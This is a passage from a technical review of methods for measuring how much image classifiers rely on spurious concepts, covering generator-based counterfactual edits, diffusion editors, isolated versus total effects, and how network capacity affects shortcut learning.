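3. Run the classifier on both images and subtract the second output from the first.
4. Repeat for many values of z and average the differences.

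The encoder-decoder estimate starts from a real photograph, so the user can choose the images. The encoder computes the photograph's z, and the decoder redraws the photograph with the opposite concept label. The estimate compares the classifier's outputs for the original and redrawn versions.

Goyal and colleagues also trained VAEs to generate features, the classifier's activations at an intermediate layer, instead of pixels. Features are easier to generate, but nobody can check an edit by looking at them. The table shows the 2019 results for BARS and the bathroom photographs.

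| Version | True CaCE | Decoder-only, pixels | Encoder-decoder, pixels | Decoder-only, features | Encoder-decoder, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARS 98/2 | 0.476 | 0.491 | 0.262 | – | – |
| BARS 99/1 | 0.585 | 0.592 | 0.304 | – | – |
| BARS 99/50 | 0.395 | 0.444 | 0.041 | – | – |
| Photographs 60/40 | 0.077 | 0.069 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.056 |
| Photographs 95/5 | 0.489 | 0.484 | 0.546 | 0.437 | 0.343 |
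| Photographs 98/2 | 0.584 | 0.520 | 0.557 | 0.498 | 0.376 |
| Photographs 99/1 | 0.611 | 0.542 | 0.566 | 0.514 | 0.423 |
| Photographs 99/50 | 0.226 | 0.173 | 0.199 | 0.152 | 0.082 |

The decoder-only estimate from pixels is always within 0.07 of the true effect. The encoder-decoder estimate does equally well on the photographs but fails on BARS. It recovers about half of the effect at 98/2 and 99/1, and at 99/50 it gives 0.04 when the true effect is 0.39, so anyone relying on it would conclude that the network ignores colour.

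Part of the problem may be that the encoder-decoder method compares a real image with a redrawn one, so the measured effect includes any effect of redrawing. Suppose redrawing alone raises the output by δ. The measured effect is then too low by δ for originally red bars and too high by δ for originally green ones. These errors cancel if the colours are equally common, but at 99/50 about three-quarters of the bars are red, which leaves an error of about −0.49δ.

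That can't explain the shortfalls at 98/2 and 99/1, where the two colours are equally common. There, the encoder may have stored colour in z despite the penalty, so that the decoder drew the original colour whatever label it received. Redrawing the image twice from the same z, once with each concept label, would remove the first error but not the second.

With features, the encoder-decoder estimate is off by 0.14 on average across the five photograph settings, compared with 0.12 for ConExp. It tends to underestimate reliance where ConExp overestimates it. A generator therefore doesn't necessarily give a better estimate than a simple difference of averages.

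The photographs were also an easy test for the VAE because it only had to generate one object in one place. Cars in street photographs vary in size, angle and position, and removing one requires filling in the background it hid.

### When the generator learns the confounding too

The main difficulty is that a generator trained on confounded images may change the class when only the concept label is changed. Suppose every horizontal bar in the training data is red and every vertical one is green, so the class and concept labels always agree. A generator could use the concept label for colour and the class label for orientation, as intended, but it could also swap them or use the concept label for both. All three generators would draw the training images equally well. For a classifier that uses only orientation, the first would correctly give colour an effect of 0, and the other two would give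 it an effect of 1.

At 99/1, the rare green horizontal and red vertical bars are enough in principle to distinguish color from orientation. But they make up only 1% of the images, so getting them wrong adds little to a decoder's training loss. The decoder-only results on BARS show that a VAE can learn the distinction from so few examples when the images are simple.

In photographs, many of the linked concepts have no label. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* notes that if only one of two linked concepts is on the generator's list, the generator may learn to change both when it is meant to change only the listed one. The risk is greater if the generator and the classifier learn from the same dataset, because they may then pick up the same spurious link. As with backdoor adjustment, the data alone can't rule this out.

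Goyal and colleagues' test on CelebA portraits is hard to interpret for this reason. They wanted to measure the effect of blond hair but had no exact edits to compare with, so they substituted edits from StarGAN, another image generator. StarGAN takes a portrait and a list of attributes and redraws the portrait to match the list. During training, attribute classifiers check its output, and a second penalty applies when it fails to recover the original portrait by reversing an edit.

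Agreement between the VAE and StarGAN would show that the VAE can reproduce the results of a different kind of image editor, but not that either one changes only the hair. Suppose a classifier's output does not depend on hair colour but rises by 0.8 when makeup is added, and both generators add makeup to a quarter of the people they turn blond. Both would give an effect of 0.2 for blond hair, although the true effect is zero. Disagreement would be more informative, because at least one of them would have to be wrong. BARS and the pasted objects are less realistic than portraits, but they are better evidence of the VAE's accuracy because the true effect is known.

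### Checking what an edit changed

Goyal and colleagues suggest two diagnostic tests. In the positive test, the generator changes the class itself, which should have a large effect on the output of a good classifier. The null test adds a dummy concept to half of the images at random, which should have almost no effect. On Colored-MNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits, the effect was 0.152 in the positive test and 0.003 in the null test.

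The null result is clearly what it should be, but 0.152 is harder to judge. If it is the average absolute change over ten digit outputs, it is close to the maximum of 0.2, because turning one digit into another changes only two of them. If it is the change in a single output, it is surprisingly small. Goyal and colleagues say that failing either test suggests the estimate is badly wrong, but that passing both does not prove it right.

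Neither test detects the main difficulty, which is that the generator may also change the class when it is used to change something else. The dummy concept has no link to the class, so the generator has no confounding to learn. The positive test shows only that the generator can change the class when that is the intended change.

A more direct check is to have someone compare the class before and after each edit. As in CFKD, the judge in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) can be a person or an unbiased network. The paper also tries an automatic judge with a mask, M, that marks each pixel as belonging to the class-defining features (+1) or not (−1). This judge goes by the sign of

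Σ |x − x̃| · M

Here x is the original image and x̃ is the edited one. A positive sum means most of the change fell on the class-defining features. The paper uses these judges to choose images for retraining a classifier, but they could also screen edits for a CaCE estimate, where a positive sum would be a warning. The mask doesn't help on BARS, because a bar's colour and orientation occupy the same pixels.

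Human checks also bound the error from edits that change the class. If judges find that the class changed in 5% of the edits, those changes can shift the estimated CaCE by at most 0.05, because a probability cannot change by more than 1. This bound does not cover other concepts that changed along with the one under test, so the judges should look for those too.

Another useful check is to redraw each portrait with every attribute unchanged, which would show how much redrawing alone changes the classifier's output. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* points out that StarGAN learns "young" as a yes-or-no attribute. When it redraws someone near the borderline with the attribute set to "young", it may make them look younger. If the same edit also adds glasses, a change in the output caused by the apparent age could be wrongly attributed to the glasses.

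### Diffusion models

Image editing has improved a great deal since 2020. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) describes a rapid shift towards diffusion models and a related family called flow-matching models. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. During training, it receives a noisy version of an image x₀,

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

and has to predict the noise, ε. The number ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step t increases, so later steps contain more noise and less of the image. To edit a photograph, the program adds enough noise to hide the details but not the layout, then removes it step by step while steering towards the desired change.

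Many of these methods change an image to move the classifier towards a different decision, and the user then looks at what changed. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* illustrates this with a classifier for smiling. In one pair of images, the mouth changes and the person really does smile, which is a true counterfactual in the study's terms. In another pair, the only change is a more opaque watermark. This is a false counterfactual, and it suggests that the classifier uses the watermark.

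This kind of search can find concepts that nobody had thought to test. But it can't measure CaCE, because it selects edits that change the classifier's output. Estimating CaCE requires edits that target the concept regardless of how the classifier responds.

Some methods also discourage the edits that an audit needs. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) penalizes changes to spurious features during the search for an edit that changes the classifier's decision. The resulting pictures are easier to interpret, but the penalty hides any reliance the classifier has on those features.

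Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, steer by concept instead. Their method, C-VCE, builds a layer of named concepts into the network that removes the noise. The network estimates which concepts are present, and the user overwrites one of them, for example changing "smiling" from 0 to 1. At each step, the program combines two noise predictions:

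ε̂ = (1 + w) · ε(x_t, c′) − w · ε(x_t)

The first uses the user's concepts, c′, and the second uses the concepts the network estimated. The weight w amplifies the difference between them. A mask limits the edit to the regions that matter most for the concept and pulls the rest of the image back towards the original.

One test on CelebA compared C-VCE with L-DVCE, an earlier diffusion method. A separate classifier detected a smile in 97.9% of the faces C-VCE edited to smile, compared with 99.8% for L-DVCE. C-VCE changed the pixels 31% less on average.

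The two methods differed much more when used to add beards to women, a combination very rare in CelebA. The separate classifier detected the change in 74.83% of L-DVCE's edits but only 1.27% of C-VCE's. Oueslati and colleagues explain that C-VCE follows the correlations in its training data, so it leaves the face largely unchanged. They consider this an advantage because L-DVCE's beards looked unnatural.

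C-VCE fails to produce rare combinations of class and concept. This is a serious fault for measuring reliance, because those combinations are what separate the concept from the class. Suppose that successfully adding a beard to a woman's portrait changes a classifier's output by 0.5, and that failed edits change nothing. Averaged over all attempts, the effect would appear to be about 0.006 with C-VCE and 0.37 with L-DVCE.

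A CaCE estimate from a generator should therefore be reported with the share of edits that succeeded. Averaging over only the successful edits would keep failed edits from diluting the estimate, but the faces on which an edit succeeds may not be typical.

C-VCE can also change too much of an image. When used to change a woman into a man, it removed her makeup but kept her long hair, because CelebA includes men with long hair. If a classifier responded to makeup, the measured effect of sex would include some of that response.

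Other diffusion editors have similar problems. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) warns that a model guided only by text prompts has to infer how concepts are related from correlations in its training data, so even a small edit can bring unwanted changes. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* reports that some faster methods change hair colour and sex together, and proposes a method designed to separate them. Better image quality does not solve this problem, since a photograph edited to make a woman's hair blond can look natural even if the program has also changed her makeup.

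Researchers disagree about how natural an edit needs to look. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) argues that clinical plausibility matters for modelling a disease but is not required for auditing a classifier. Its method takes a scan that the classifier labels healthy and inserts pixel values that drove the classifier's decisions on similar images, until the classifier labels the scan diseased.

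The argument is sound if the aim is to find out what can change the classifier's decision. But a rough edit can also add sharp edges or odd textures, and the classifier may respond to those instead of the concept. Comparing it with an equally rough edit that leaves the concept unchanged would help tell the two apart.

### Isolated and total effects

Even with a perfect image editor, researchers must decide whether making someone older should also turn their hair grey. The isolated effect is measured by changing the concept while holding the other listed concepts fixed. The total effect also includes the effect of any changes the concept causes in those other concepts.

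*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* measures both. It uses StarGAN to edit CelebA portraits and a causal model to determine which other attributes should change. The figures below are probabilities that an edit changes the classifier's decision.

| Edit | Portraits | Isolated effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add makeup | Young women without makeup whom the classifier calls unattractive | 0.353 | 0.410 |
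| Make older | One young woman | 0.0 | 0.121 |
| Make older | Young people whom the classifier calls young | 0.966 | 0.972 |

In the single portrait, the difference comes from grey hair and glasses. The classifier still classified the woman as young when StarGAN made her older without adding either one, but classified her as old when StarGAN added one of them. The total effect of 0.121 is therefore the causal model's probability that growing older would give her grey hair, glasses or both.

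Grey hair also had a large effect by itself. Adding it changed the decision from young to old for 58% of the men and 18% of the women. The editing may account for some of this effect, since StarGAN produced lower-quality pictures of grey hair, probably because CelebA has few examples.

The isolated effect is the right measure for an audit of reliance, but its value depends on which concepts are listed. If "young" is the only concept listed, its isolated and total effects are the same. If the list also includes every visible sign of age, holding those signs fixed leaves nothing in the photograph to change, so the isolated effect is zero.

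The total effect depends on the causal model, but not on the list in this way. In the model for the makeup example, makeup influences whether a nose looks pointed and whether eyebrows look arched, and both of these influence the classifier. The researchers built the causal model partly from correlations in CelebA and used a language model to help decide the direction of the arrows. If makeup and pointed noses appear together only because of how the portraits were chosen, the difference between 0.353 and 0.410 is not a real effect of makeup.

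TCAV ranked arched eyebrows as the most helpful addition for being classified as attractive, with scores of 0.995 for women and 0.977 for men. In the framework's results, adding them changed the decision for 3.4% of the women and 0.3% of the men. The gap between the scores and the percentages means little, because TCAV scores don't measure effect size.

The difference in direction is more informative. Removing arched eyebrows made the classifier call 8.5% of women and 21.4% of men attractive, although TCAV indicated that removal would lower the attractiveness score for almost everyone. The researchers suggest that concepts correlated with arched eyebrows may have distorted the TCAV scores.

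The edits may be misleading too. Giving women a five o'clock shadow changed the classifier's decision to "attractive" for 13.9% of them. Either the classifier oddly associates stubble with attractiveness in women, or StarGAN changed something else about their faces.

### Edits made by people

People made the edits in CEBaB, Abraham and colleagues' collection of edited restaurant reviews, so there is no need to trust a generator. Five people then labelled each text, and in 99% of cases the majority agreed that the edit had achieved its goal.

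Most methods were no better at predicting how each edit would change a model's output than the simple baseline of using another real review with matching labels. ConExp, TCAV and CausaLM did worse than this baseline in the main test. CausaLM controls for a confounder by retraining the language model to forget one concept while preserving another that is linked to it, but this did not guarantee a good estimate. Only S-Learner and INLP matched the best result on any measure. S-Learner predicts the model's output from all the concept labels, while INLP removes from the activations any direction that a linear classifier can use to detect the concept.

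The comparison favored some methods over others. The baseline was given the change the editor had been asked to make, such as from bad food to good food, while TCAV was not. Abraham and colleagues also had to adapt TCAV to return derivatives instead of its usual output, the share of derivatives that are positive. The result shows that TCAV poorly predicts effect sizes on individual reviews, a task it was not designed for.

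Later researchers have tested new methods on CEBaB. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) adds an intervention step to INLP and to LEACE, another method for removing concepts from activations. This improved only the estimated size of effects for INLP and only their estimated direction for LEACE. The modified methods only occasionally beat the others. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023) has a language model write the edited reviews and uses the human-written edits to check the resulting estimates. Image researchers could validate a generator the same way if they had a set of trusted edits.

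No such benchmark appears to exist for photographs. *CausalVLBench* (2025) contains pairs of images from before and after an intervention, but they show simple physical systems, such as a pendulum. The benchmark also tests whether models that process both images and text can reason about causes, not whether an explanation of a classifier is correct. COCO-Miniplaces has exact edits, but they are made by pasting in objects. Balakrishnan and colleagues came closer to CEBaB's approach by having people label the faces that their generator produced, but they used the faces to study errors in face classifiers, not to compare explanation methods.

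For some concepts, researchers could photograph the pairs themselves. With a camera on a tripod, they could photograph a bicycle with and without a car behind it, then remove the bicycle and photograph the street with and without the car. Several people could confirm that nothing else had changed. Researchers could then use the pairs to measure how much the car affects classifiers trained on confounded photographs, including some classifiers that had learned to ignore cars, and score TCAV, VAEs and diffusion editors against those measurements. This would work for objects and lighting, but not for age or sex, because researchers can't photograph the same person with only their age or sex changed.

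## How the classifier's capacity changes the size of the effect

Two classifiers trained on the same photographs can rely on a concept to different degrees, so an effect measured on one may not hold for the other. One possible reason is a difference in capacity, which is how complex a function a network can fit. Researchers usually vary capacity by changing a network's depth, width (units per layer) or number of parameters. Goyal and colleagues compared networks of different capacity on coloured digits, and the most complex one tended to rely most on colour.

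### Coloured digits

Colored-MNIST adds colour to MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The class label is the digit, from 0 to 9, and the concept is its colour. Each digit has its own mean colour, and the colour of each image comes from a normal distribution around that mean, with the same spread, s, for every digit. When s is small, all the 3s have nearly the same colour, so colour nearly identifies the digit. When s is larger, the colours of different digits overlap more.

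Goyal and colleagues trained a ResNet-100, a very deep image network, at each of seven values of s. They grouped the colours into 13 kinds and compared the network's outputs for the same digit in different colours. Since there are ten outputs, they averaged the absolute change over all of them:

effect = (1/10) Σ |pₖ(original) − pₖ(recoloured)|

Here pₖ is the probability the network gives digit k. The effect cannot exceed 0.2, because even moving all the probability from one digit to another changes the ten outputs by only 2 in total. Multiplying an effect by five gives the share of the probability that moves between digits.

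| Spread s | True effect | ConExp | ConExp minus true effect (arithmetic) | Difference as a share of the true effect (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | 0.094 | 0.154 | 0.060 | 64% |
| 0.025 | 0.089 | 0.147 | 0.058 | 65% |
| 0.030 | 0.076 | 0.135 | 0.059 | 78% |
| 0.035 | 0.068 | 0.133 | 0.065 | 96% |
| 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.121 | 0.060 | 98% |
| 0.045 | 0.062 | 0.131 | 0.069 | 111% |
| 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.118 | 0.060 | 103% |

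At the strongest bias, recolouring moves about 47% of the probability, and at the weakest about 29%. ConExp is too high by about 0.06 to 0.07 throughout. The true effect shrinks as the bias weakens, so the relative error grows, and in the last two rows ConExp is more than twice the true effect.

The formula for ConExp's error on BARS may explain why the difference stays so steady. It multiplies the network's reliance on the class feature by the strength of the link between concept and class. As the bias weakens, the link weakens too, but the network relies more on the shape of the digit. Applied roughly to the first and last rows, the formula gives 0.53 × 0.57 and 0.71 × 0.42, both about 0.30, which is 0.06 on this dataset's scale. The match is partly circular, because the strength of the link comes from the same figures.

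TCAV scores fell by 27% over the same range, from 0.160 to 0.117, while the true effect fell by 38%. Only the trend in the TCAV scores is informative, because they cannot be on the scale used for BARS, where 0.5 is neutral.

The VAE estimates were much more accurate. Both the decoder-only and the encoder-decoder estimates were within 0.005 of the true effect in every row, although the encoder-decoder estimate had failed badly on BARS. Estimates from a VAE with a convolutional encoder were 8–49% closer to the true effect than those from a simpler VAE with only fully connected layers.

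### A larger network that relied more on colour

Goyal and colleagues repeated the experiment with a ResNet-1 and with a simple network of two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. They report that the link between colour and digit tended to affect the ResNet-100 more than the simpler classifiers. They give no figures, so it is not known how large the difference was or whether it held at every value of s.

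The paper's opening example, which is hypothetical, suggests the opposite of the result from the digits experiment. In the example, the classifier ignores cars because it is "powerful enough" to recognise bicycles without them. Both outcomes are plausible. Extra capacity can let a network learn a class feature that a smaller network could not compute, but it can also let a network rely on the spurious concept for most images and memorise the exceptions.

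A better class feature would help more with bicycles than with digits. Even small convolutional networks can classify MNIST digits almost perfectly, so a ResNet-100 has little left to learn about their shapes. Bicycles vary in angle, size and position, and other objects often hide part of them, so a car might be a much easier cue for a small network to use. Extra capacity could therefore reduce reliance on cars in the bicycle task without reducing reliance on colour in the digit task.

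This explanation is untested, and the three networks differed in more than capacity. A ResNet, unlike a simple convolutional network, has shortcut connections that carry activations past some of its layers. The networks may also have differed in how well they fitted the training images or how confident their outputs were.

### Memorising the exceptions

The best-known evidence that extra capacity can do harm comes from *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020), which studied networks with more than enough parameters to classify every training image correctly. One task was to separate blond from non-blond people in CelebA, where few blond people are men. The other was to separate waterbirds from landbirds in Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds, with most waterbirds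 on water and most landbirds on land.

They divided the images into four groups, one for each combination of class and spurious concept, and recorded the error in the worst group. During training, they gave rare groups more weight so that each group counted equally. For CelebA, they varied the width of a ResNet-10 from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they trained a linear classifier on up to 10,000 random features computed from the activations of a fixed, pretrained ResNet-18.

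| Task | Model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Width 1 | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA | Large enough to fit every image | 0% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds | Large enough to fit every image | 0% | 42.4% at best |

Average test error fell as the models grew, so someone who looked only at average accuracy would have chosen the larger models. These models classified every blond man in the training set correctly but misclassified most new blond men. They had memorised the rare cases instead of learning a pattern that applied to other blond men.

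Sagawa and colleagues explain this by comparing how much a model must memorise under each strategy. A model that relies on the spurious concept has to memorise the exceptions. A model that relies on the class feature has to memorise every image in which that feature is too noisy to give the right answer. In a simplified linear model, they proved that the squared size of the weights, ‖w‖², obeys these bounds:

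Spurious concept only: ‖w‖² ≤ γ₁² + γ₂·n_min/σ², for at least one solution

Class feature only: ‖w‖² ≥ γ₃·n/σ², for every solution

Here n is the number of training images, n_min is the number of exceptions, σ² is the variance of the noise that the model can use to memorise images, and the γs are constants. Among solutions that fit the training set perfectly, training favours the one with the smallest weights. If exceptions are rare enough, that solution relies on the spurious concept.

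In the simulation by Sagawa and colleagues, 300 of the 3,000 training examples (10%) are exceptions. The spurious concept is almost free of noise, but the class feature by itself gives the wrong answer for about 480 examples (16%). A model that relies on the spurious concept therefore has less to memorise. If 20% of the examples were exceptions, it would have to memorise 600, which is more than if it relied on the class feature. This count is crude because a model can combine the two features, but it agrees with the direction of the results. Large models had a worst-group error of about 55%, compared with 28.5% for the best small model. When the researchers made the groups equal in size, the large models did better than all the small ones.

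However, memorisation can't fully explain the results on BARS. Orientation is never ambiguous in BARS, so a network that relies on it has nothing to memorise. Yet the network trained at 99/1 still relied heavily on colour. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that their argument assumes the spurious concept is less noisy than the class feature, and that a network might also prefer the spurious concept because the class feature is more complex.

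Their finding also depends on the extra weight given to rare groups. Under ordinary training, the worst-group error was above 50% on CelebA and around 44% on Waterbirds at every model size. Small models did well only when the weighting heavily penalised mistakes on examples from rare groups and the models lacked the capacity to memorise those examples. Since most classifiers are trained without such weights, the finding is weak evidence that making an ordinary classifier larger will make it rely more on a spurious concept.

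### Larger networks under ordinary training

A year later, *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) tested ordinary training more widely. The researchers varied the depth and width of several kinds of image network and of BERT, a language model. They trained ResNets and BERT both from random starting weights and after pretraining, in which a network first learns another task from a large dataset. They tested the other kinds only with pretraining. Larger networks did no worse on the worst group in any of these comparisons.

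The benefit of a larger network depended on pretraining. On Waterbirds, a pretrained ResNet-152 had about 18.39% less worst-group error than a pretrained ResNet-18. Networks trained from random weights gained almost nothing from extra size. On two CelebA tasks, size made little difference even with pretraining.

The gains on Waterbirds fit the idea that capacity helps a network learn a harder class feature, but the feature may have come from pretraining. Waterbirds has only 4,795 training images, 56 of which show waterbirds on land, and a large network can learn more about birds from ImageNet than a small one can. Comparing pretrained networks therefore varies both capacity and the quality of the starting features. Goyal and colleagues' results on bathrooms have the same problem, because their two sets of networks had different pretraining.

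Worst-group error is also an imperfect substitute for reliance. For waterbirds in Waterbirds, it can be split into two parts:

error on land = error on water + effect of replacing water with land

The second part is the causal effect of the background on the network's decisions, provided that the birds pasted onto land and water are otherwise alike. One network might misclassify 40% of waterbirds on land and 5% of those on water, while another misclassifies 40% and 30%. Both have the same worst-group error, but the background effect is 35 percentage points for the first and 10 for the second. The split doesn't work for CelebA, because blond men and blond women differ in more than the spurious concept.

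A large network might therefore have a lower error on the worst group because it recognises birds better on any background. Publishing the errors for all four groups would show how much of the improvement came from a smaller background effect.

### Features that are easier to learn

A network may not use a class feature even if it has enough capacity to compute it. In Hermann and Lampinen's binary-digit experiment, a single linear layer could not have computed the hard feature, so it would have had to use the easy one. Their five-layer network could compute the hard feature but still relied more on the easy one, even when the easy feature was somewhat less reliable.

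We can partly predict which feature a network will rely on before training it. Hermann and Lampinen trained image networks on pictures in which two features predicted the label equally well. The networks relied more on colour than shape, and more on shape than texture. This order matched how well probes could recover the features from untrained networks. This reliance on simpler features, called simplicity bias, could explain why a network that can easily recognise digits still relies on their colour.

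In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguished a feature's predictivity, which is how often it gives the right label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. They generated data with a class feature that was right 90% of the time and a spurious feature that was right less often but influenced the input more. They then tested each network on a grid with every combination of the two features, so that neither predicted the other. This avoids the confounding that distorts ConExp.

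Their score measures how much more closely the network's decisions follow the spurious feature than the class feature. They subtract the score of the best possible classifier for the same data, because relying somewhat on a correlated feature can improve accuracy. They call the difference shortcut bias, and it lies between −1 and 1.

Shortcut bias increased with depth when the training data stayed the same. The spurious feature predicted the class correctly 85% of the time and had 64 times the amplitude of the class feature. Linear models had almost no bias, but adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear units produced one, and an eight-layer network reached a bias of 0.53 in one example. These results agree with the digit results better than the worst-group studies do, and they measure reliance more directly. However, the inputs were lists of 100 numbers, not images, and the difference in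 amplitude was extreme.

Hermann and colleagues also derived a rule for when a network with one hidden layer should favour a feature. With aᵢ for the availability of feature i and ρᵢ for its predictivity, an approximation for very wide networks gives greater sensitivity to feature 1 when

a₁μ₁ > a₂μ₂, where μᵢ = Φ⁻¹(ρᵢ)

and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal curve. If a spurious feature is right 80% of the time and the class feature 90%, μ is 0.84 for the first and 1.28 for the second. The network should then favour the spurious feature once it is about 1.5 times as available. The rule gives only the direction of the preference. In the derivation, the difference between the two sensitivities first appears in a ninth derivative, so it says little about how large the preference would be in practice.

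In images, a feature's availability can depend simply on its size. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. The network relied more on the spurious shape when it covered four times the area of the other, even if it was less predictive. On Waterbirds, making the bird larger or removing colour from the background made networks more accurate on birds whose background was typical of the other class.

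*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that the measured availability of a spurious label rose with its correlation with the class label, so a study can't assume that availability stays fixed when the correlation changes. In a Waterbirds test, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch learned one version of the spurious label faster than the true label early in training and another version more slowly. The network could therefore appear to rely on different concepts depending on when training stopped.

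### Separating capacity from the rest of training

The effect of capacity depends on the amount of training data. A network that can memorise ten exceptions may be unable to memorise ten thousand, so doubling both its size and its training set might leave its reliance on the spurious concept unchanged. Goyal and colleagues' small network for BARS learned to ignore colour at 90/10, but only with enough training data. The same share of exceptions can therefore have different effects in small and large datasets. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* notes that, with medical images, a network can easily overfit the few exceptions in a small dataset and still rely on the spurious concept.

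The composition of the data can matter more than its amount. Sagawa and colleagues discarded images until all four groups were the same size, which left 3.4% of the CelebA training set. A large network trained on the remaining images had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on the full set. Their average errors were similar, at 11.1% and 11.3% respectively. When the groups were balanced, extra capacity reduced both worst-group and average error.

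Regularisation, which penalises large weights, can stop a large network from memorising. When Sagawa and colleagues combined a strong penalty with extra weight for rare groups, the worst-group error of their large models fell considerably, but the penalty did not help under ordinary training. With the combination, larger models now did better on Waterbirds, though a small network still gave the best result on CelebA.

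*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) studies regularisation and extra parameters in a common mathematical framework. It proves a trade-off between reliance on a spurious feature and error on test data with the same correlations. A network chosen for its accuracy on such data may therefore use the spurious feature. The proof concerns regression models, so it doesn't show how strong the trade-off is in an image classifier.

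The learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each training step, can matter too. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) found that networks trained with higher rates, including a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, made less use of backgrounds and textures. It measured the use of backgrounds by how much of a pixel-level explanation fell outside the object. This is weaker evidence than editing the background, but it is a reason to control the learning rate when comparing networks.

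Pham and colleagues used the same training settings for all network sizes within a series, but different settings for pretrained networks and those trained from scratch. On Waterbirds, they trained ResNets of different depths with a learning rate of 0.0005 if pretrained and 0.01 if not. If higher learning rates reduce reliance on backgrounds, this difference favoured the networks trained from scratch, so it is unlikely to explain why the pretrained ones did better.

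### The same score for different networks

Capacity can change how much a classifier really relies on a concept without changing the explanation much. Suppose two networks learn from the 90/10 version of BARS. One ignores colour, and the other has a colour effect of 0.6. Both are certain of their answer when colour and orientation agree. The earlier formula for ConExp and the two-unit model of TCAV, with a mean-difference vector fitted to confounded images, give these results:

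| Network | True effect | ConExp | ConExp's error | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores colour | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.0 |
| Relies on colour | 0.6 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 1.0 |

A TCAV score of 1.0 gives roughly the right impression of the second network, where colour matters a great deal, and the wrong impression of the first. Confirming the score for one network by recolouring bars doesn't show that it is right for a larger or smaller one.

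ConExp's error is larger for a network that relies less on colour. If the ResNet-100 relied more on colour than the simpler networks and was about as accurate, its ConExp errors were probably smaller. The errors of 64% to 111% on Colored-MNIST may therefore understate how misleading ConExp would be for a small network trained on the same digits.

### An experiment that varies capacity alone

A direct test could use two digits and two colours, so that the effect can range from −1 to 1. Each digit would usually appear in its own colour, with exceptions in 1% of images in one version and 10% in another. Each version would be made once with clear digits and once with heavily blurred ones, to vary how hard the digits are to recognise without changing the colours.

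All the networks would have the same architecture and training images. One series would vary only the width and another only the depth, since the published results for the two differ. Each size would need about ten networks with different random starting weights. Hermann and Lampinen found that networks trained on a harder feature, such as texture, varied more from one run to the next, so a single network per size could be misleading.

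Large networks usually fit their training images sooner, so researchers could compare networks both after a fixed number of steps and when each network's training error first falls to a fixed level. They should also repeat the comparisons at several learning rates, with and without regularisation. A trend that appears at only one setting depends on that setting and is not a general effect of capacity.

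To measure reliance on colour, researchers would recolour new test digits and record the change in the output, separately for each digit. They should also report the change in the score before the network converts it to a probability, because greater confidence can make the change in probability larger or smaller. For example, if the score counts the digit twice as heavily as its colour, a digit might score 3 in one colour and 1 in the other. The probabilities then differ by 0.22, but doubling both scores reduces the difference to 0.12. If colour counts twice as heavily as the digit, the scores are 3 and −1, and doubling them raises the difference from 0.68 to 0.88. A large network could therefore show a different effect from a small one just because it is more confident.

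Researchers should explain every network using the same two sets of concept images, one balanced and one confounded. For ConExp, the error is the difference between its estimate and the effect of recolouring. For TCAV, researchers could count how often colour gets a significant TCAV score in networks whose output barely responds to colour.

Comparing accuracy on exceptions in the training set with accuracy on new exceptions would help tell the two mechanisms apart. If large networks memorise, they should classify the training exceptions correctly but often fail on new ones, and the effect of colour should rise with size. If capacity helps them learn a harder class feature, the effect should fall with size, mainly for the blurred digits, and accuracy on new exceptions should rise. Both could happen in the same series of networks, with reliance on colour falling until the network can recognise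 the digits and rising once it can memorise the exceptions. Comparing only three networks, as Goyal and colleagues did, could miss this pattern. If the effect does not change with size, as Pham and colleagues' results for untrained networks might suggest, the difference on Colored-MNIST probably came from something other than capacity.

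## Classifiers that predict through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model is built around named concepts from the start, so nobody has to look for them in the network afterwards. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe it as two functions joined together:

ĉ = g(x) and ŷ = f(ĉ)

The network g turns an image x into one number per concept, such as "black wings" or "bone spur". The final step, f, computes the class from those numbers alone. If f is a weighted sum, its weights show how much each number contributes to each class. Explaining such a classifier doesn't require fitting a concept vector, which confounded concept images could bias.

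Users can also change a unit and see the effect on the output. For example, a radiologist who notices that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can switch off the bone-spur unit. On knee X-rays graded from 0 to 3, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. On CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, the best bottleneck model misidentified 19.9% of the birds, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network.

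The design gives some protection against confounding. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own kind of background, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The bottleneck models misidentified 48–50% of the birds and the ordinary network 63%. Many species have black wings, so the "black wings" unit was trained on black wings against many backgrounds. The two classes of bars would offer much less of this variety.

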